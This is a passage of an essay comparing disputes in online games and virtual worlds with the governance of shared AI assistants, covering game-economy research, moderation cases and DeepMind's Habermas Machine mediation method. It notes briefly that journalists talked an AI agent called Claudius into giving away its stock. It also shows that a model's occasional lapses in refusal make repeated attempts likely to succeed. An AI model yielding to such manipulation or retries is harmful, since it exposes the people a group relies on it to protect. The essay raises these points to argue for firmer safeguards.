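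This pattern fits game theory, which predicts that people who need to coordinate will settle on one place, though accidents of history can decide which. Nobody can rerun the history of Los Angeles to see whether the television industry would end up elsewhere, but *EverQuest* had in effect run its history 40 times. Castronova (2005), in *On the Research Value of Large Games*, compared such games to the supercolliders physicists use, and had "no doubt" that the core theories of economics worked the same way in games as on Earth.

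Vili Lehdonvirta replied in *Virtual Worlds Don't Exist* that a game server isn't a separate society. Players might have voted for a marketplace on an outside forum, or brought the custom from another server. A forum vote would still be a way of coordinating, so it wouldn't refute the theory. But if customs spread between servers, Castronova had fewer than 40 independent trials.

In 2010, the communication researcher Dmitri Williams proposed a more cautious approach, the "mapping principle", which starts from the observation that some behaviour in virtual worlds closely resembles behaviour elsewhere. As Ahmad, Shen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Predicting Real World Behaviors from Virtual World Data*, researchers have to establish the resemblance case by case. They can't even assume that one virtual world is like another.

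### When findings from games held elsewhere

In 2009, Williams, Castronova and others tested whether a game's economy behaves like an offline one, using 314 million transactions in *EverQuest II*. The economy followed the patterns expected offline, but with much wilder swings, according to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*. On one server, inflation exceeded 50 percent in five months. A finding from a game can therefore misstate the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right.

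*EverQuest II* also had "gold farmers", who collected game money to sell for real money. The company banned those it caught, so they avoided trading directly with one another and used intermediaries to hide. Ahmad and colleagues describe a study that found the farmers' networks were more like those of drug dealers in Calgary than like other social networks. A plausible reason is that both groups were selling something scarce while the authorities tried to stop them.

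A statistical likeness without such a reason is weaker evidence. *Analyses of a Virtual World* (2016) reports "striking statistical similarities" between social structures in the online game *Pardus* and those offline. Another team found that one model reproduced the sizes of both *World of Warcraft* guilds and Los Angeles street gangs, and concluded that both formed by gathering people with useful skills. But when Ahmad and colleagues tried the model on guilds in *EverQuest II*, they got nearly the opposite result. There, a model in which people joined others like themselves worked, although the team that studied gangs had ruled out that explanation.

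The most famous comparison was between a plague in *World of Warcraft* and real epidemics. In September 2005, the game's developers gave a monster a contagious spell, which players' pets accidentally carried out of its dungeon. Some players fled to crowded cities and infected them, some rushed to help the sick, and others spread the disease on purpose. Researchers hoped that such behaviour could improve models of real epidemics. But a dead character soon comes back to life, so players had much less to fear than people in a real epidemic. After Covid, public-health researchers McVernon and Vally (2022) wrote in *Did an accidental 'blood plague' in World of Warcraft help scientists model COVID better?* that they had not seen data from games used in disease models "in any meaningful way".

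The Corrupted Blood plague was still a useful source of ideas. Nina Fefferman, who co-wrote a study of it, told PC Gamer that it had led her to study how people's perceptions of a threat change their behaviour (*The researchers who once studied WoW's Corrupted Blood plague are now fighting the coronavirus*).

People may also carry habits from one setting to another. *League of Legends* rewards players who specialise, while *Teamfight Tactics*, by the same company, rewards those who vary their strategy. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who played both. Those who varied their play in one game tended to vary it in the other, though the best players adapted somewhat. However, the incentives to change were small. Moving from the least to the most flexible play was associated with a win rate about 0.9 percentage points lower in *League of Legends* and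 3.5 points higher in *Teamfight Tactics*. The study also measured strategies, not how people treated each other, so it can't show that someone who griefs in a game would also sabotage an assistant at work.

### A refusal is more like a verdict than a lock

A Minecraft land claim stops Jo every time, but a model's refusals are less reliable. If a model refuses Colin's harmful request 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, he has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Lessons from land claims and combat flags therefore apply to the software around a model, but not to the model's own refusals. Those are more like the decisions of LambdaMOO's arbitrators or the Tribunal's jurors, who also considered what people said and didn't always agree. This inconsistency strengthens the lesson that people need a way to appeal.

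Frey and colleagues argue that rigid code copes badly with situations nobody anticipated and with people who use its rules maliciously. *Second Life*'s grey goo fence blocked a teacher, whereas a model might have recognised that the teacher was only giving a lesson.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) traces both this strength and the unreliability to the fact that language models don't follow fixed rules. This lets them handle very varied requests, but it also means people can't fully predict or inspect what they do. The birdwatchers could sensibly let a model decide whether an odd request deserves an exception, but they would be unwise to rely on it to protect the nest site without a restriction enforced in code, since one mistake would be enough to expose it.

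### When the assistant speaks for everyone

The birdwatchers' assistant posts in the group's name, so if Owen gets it to publish the nest site, readers may assume Dilip agreed. By contrast, when Jo took Kit's tower apart, nobody thought the Minecraft server had done it on behalf of the other players.

The nearest precedent is Mr. Bungle's voodoo doll, which showed characters doing things their players hadn't chosen. An assistant can do something similar by accident, for example if it writes "the group thinks" in a summary of a discussion and leaves out the one person who objected.

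This weakens the case for copying *Old School RuneScape*'s polls. A player who voted against adding the Sailing skill can mostly ignore it, but Dilip can't ignore a statement that other people attribute to him. *EverQuest*'s rule that both players must consent to a fight is a better model, at least for posts that name a member or imply that everyone agrees.

### What copying an assistant divides

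Koster objects that separate worlds sort people into like-minded groups. That objection applies much less to copying an assistant, because the birdwatchers would still meet, talk and go on walks together. But giving them private copies wouldn't settle a dispute over the one public page.

Separate copies could also lead to misunderstandings. The markets in *EverQuest*'s identical worlds developed different customs, and the birdwatchers' copies probably would too, because each would remember different conversations. Owen's copy might learn that "the pit" means the sandpit, while Ines's learns that it means a quarry. Each copy would serve its own user well, but if Owen and Ines arranged to meet at the pit, they could end up in different places.

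### Colleagues have names and an employer

Frey and Sumner describe most Minecraft players as anonymous and often immature. Colleagues usually know each other's names, and their employer can discipline them. A griefer with hundreds of accounts can keep playing after a ban, but an employee normally has one work account and wants to keep the job. Deliberate sabotage should therefore be rarer at work than in a game, and penalties should deter it better.

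Real names don't prevent quarrels, though. MediaMOO's members used theirs, and its council still spent a year arguing over trivial issues. Journalists from the same newsroom talked Claudius into giving away its stock, although a company had invited them to test it. Players aren't always strangers either. Lehdonvirta notes that relatives and business contacts play together, and that some players get to know each other offline so they can trust each other in the game.

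A false accusation can do more damage when everyone is identifiable. One of SamIAm's accusers had to contact his workplace to cause trouble for him there, but an accusation about someone's use of a workplace assistant is already made at work. This strengthens the lesson from his case that people should be told what they are accused of and allowed to answer. A log that discourages sabotage may also discourage honest disagreement, since an employee might not tell the assistant that a plan is bad if the manager who made it can read the conversation.

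### When the employer chose the tool

At work, the employer usually chooses and pays for the assistant, so the provider worries much more about losing the employer than about losing any one employee. An employee might be able to stop using the assistant, but would still have to work with documents and schedules it had changed for other people. In Minecraft, operators are restrained because players can easily leave, but that restraint would do little for this employee.

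Staff need more say if they can't leave, but their employer may have little reason to offer it. Frey and colleagues point out that an operator who consults users only to make the rules seem legitimate needs no more than a suggestion box or a non-binding poll. CCP and Jagex gave way after players cancelled subscriptions, which employees can't do. But employees have some protections that players lacked, such as unions and employment law.

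### The Habermas Machine

The software of a virtual world could count votes or stop a fight, but a person had to think of a compromise. A language model can suggest one. The best-known test of this is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
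2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements. There might be 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group one or more of the top drafts.
5. The members choose a draft and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write new ones.

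The main study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI but not in groups that talked without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. They also report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their support, while the revised ones gave minority views extra weight.

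Extra weight might help Dilip, but the election could hurt him. The researchers combined the rankings with the Schulze method, under which a draft wins if it would beat every other draft in a two-way vote. Suppose the drafts were the four options in the birdwatchers' earlier table. The system would recommend posting the exact site now, the option Dilip dreads, because it would beat both posting the area and posting the site later by four votes to two, and posting nothing by five to one.

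A mediator can also add a fifth draft, perhaps suggesting that Dilip take the members to see the bee-eaters and that the group publish the site after the chicks have flown. If Ines and Hugh mostly wanted to see the birds themselves, they could join Marta and Dilip in preferring this draft to immediate publication, and it would win four to two.

This gives some reason to be less pessimistic about direct democracy than LambdaMOO's experience suggests. Players there often deadlocked over proposals that won a majority but not two-thirds, and a mediator might have found versions that more of them could accept. The mediator could also have summarised the hundreds of messages that Bruckman had no time to read. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time,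 but Dilip would have to trust his representative to argue his case.

Agreement on a statement may also resolve very little. "We care about birds and about the people who love them" might please all six birdwatchers without settling whether the assistant should publish the nest site. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a broader objection from the critic Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. The people in the experiments were also discussing public policy, and didn't have to live with a decision that the machine would carry out.

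Some people may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it. They had not seen what an AI mediator could produce, so experience might change their minds.

Somebody must also choose the voting rule. Tessler and colleagues note that a different rule could give minorities more influence. Whoever chooses the rule for the birdwatchers will be making a social decision, as LambdaMOO's wizards did when they programmed petitions.

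### The disputes that nobody wrote about

People are more likely to write about a spectacular conflict than an uneventful year. Suppose 1,000 online communities set up councils and 50 of the councils collapse. If journalists write about ten collapses and one success, a reader will see ten failures in 11 cases, although 95 percent of the councils survived. The funeral raid in *World of Warcraft* became famous through the raiders' video, while players who held peaceful memorials had much less reason to publicise them.

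Academic case studies can have the opposite bias. Frey and colleagues warn that such studies favour successes, and the interviews with moderators on Discord and NoSleep came from communities that had lasted. Even Frey and Sumner's survey of thousands of Minecraft servers had to leave out most of the servers they contacted. Much of the evidence therefore omits ordinary communities that continued without much success or closed after a few uneventful months.

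Companies also control much of the data. Ahmad and colleagues explain that researchers often need a company's cooperation and must sign confidentiality agreements, so other researchers can't easily check the results or repeat the study in another game.

The evidence on shared assistants is newer and probably even more skewed toward failures. Shapira and colleagues asked people to break their agents, and the journalists who tested Claudius were looking for a story. A family whose assistant has ordered groceries for a year without causing a quarrel is unlikely to report it.

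These biases make it hard to say how often something happens, but they distort the evidence about how it happens less. The spheres in *Second Life* showed that objects that keep doubling can overwhelm a server, even if people rarely release them. MediaMOO's council showed that unclear duties can lead to bitter arguments, but not how often they do.
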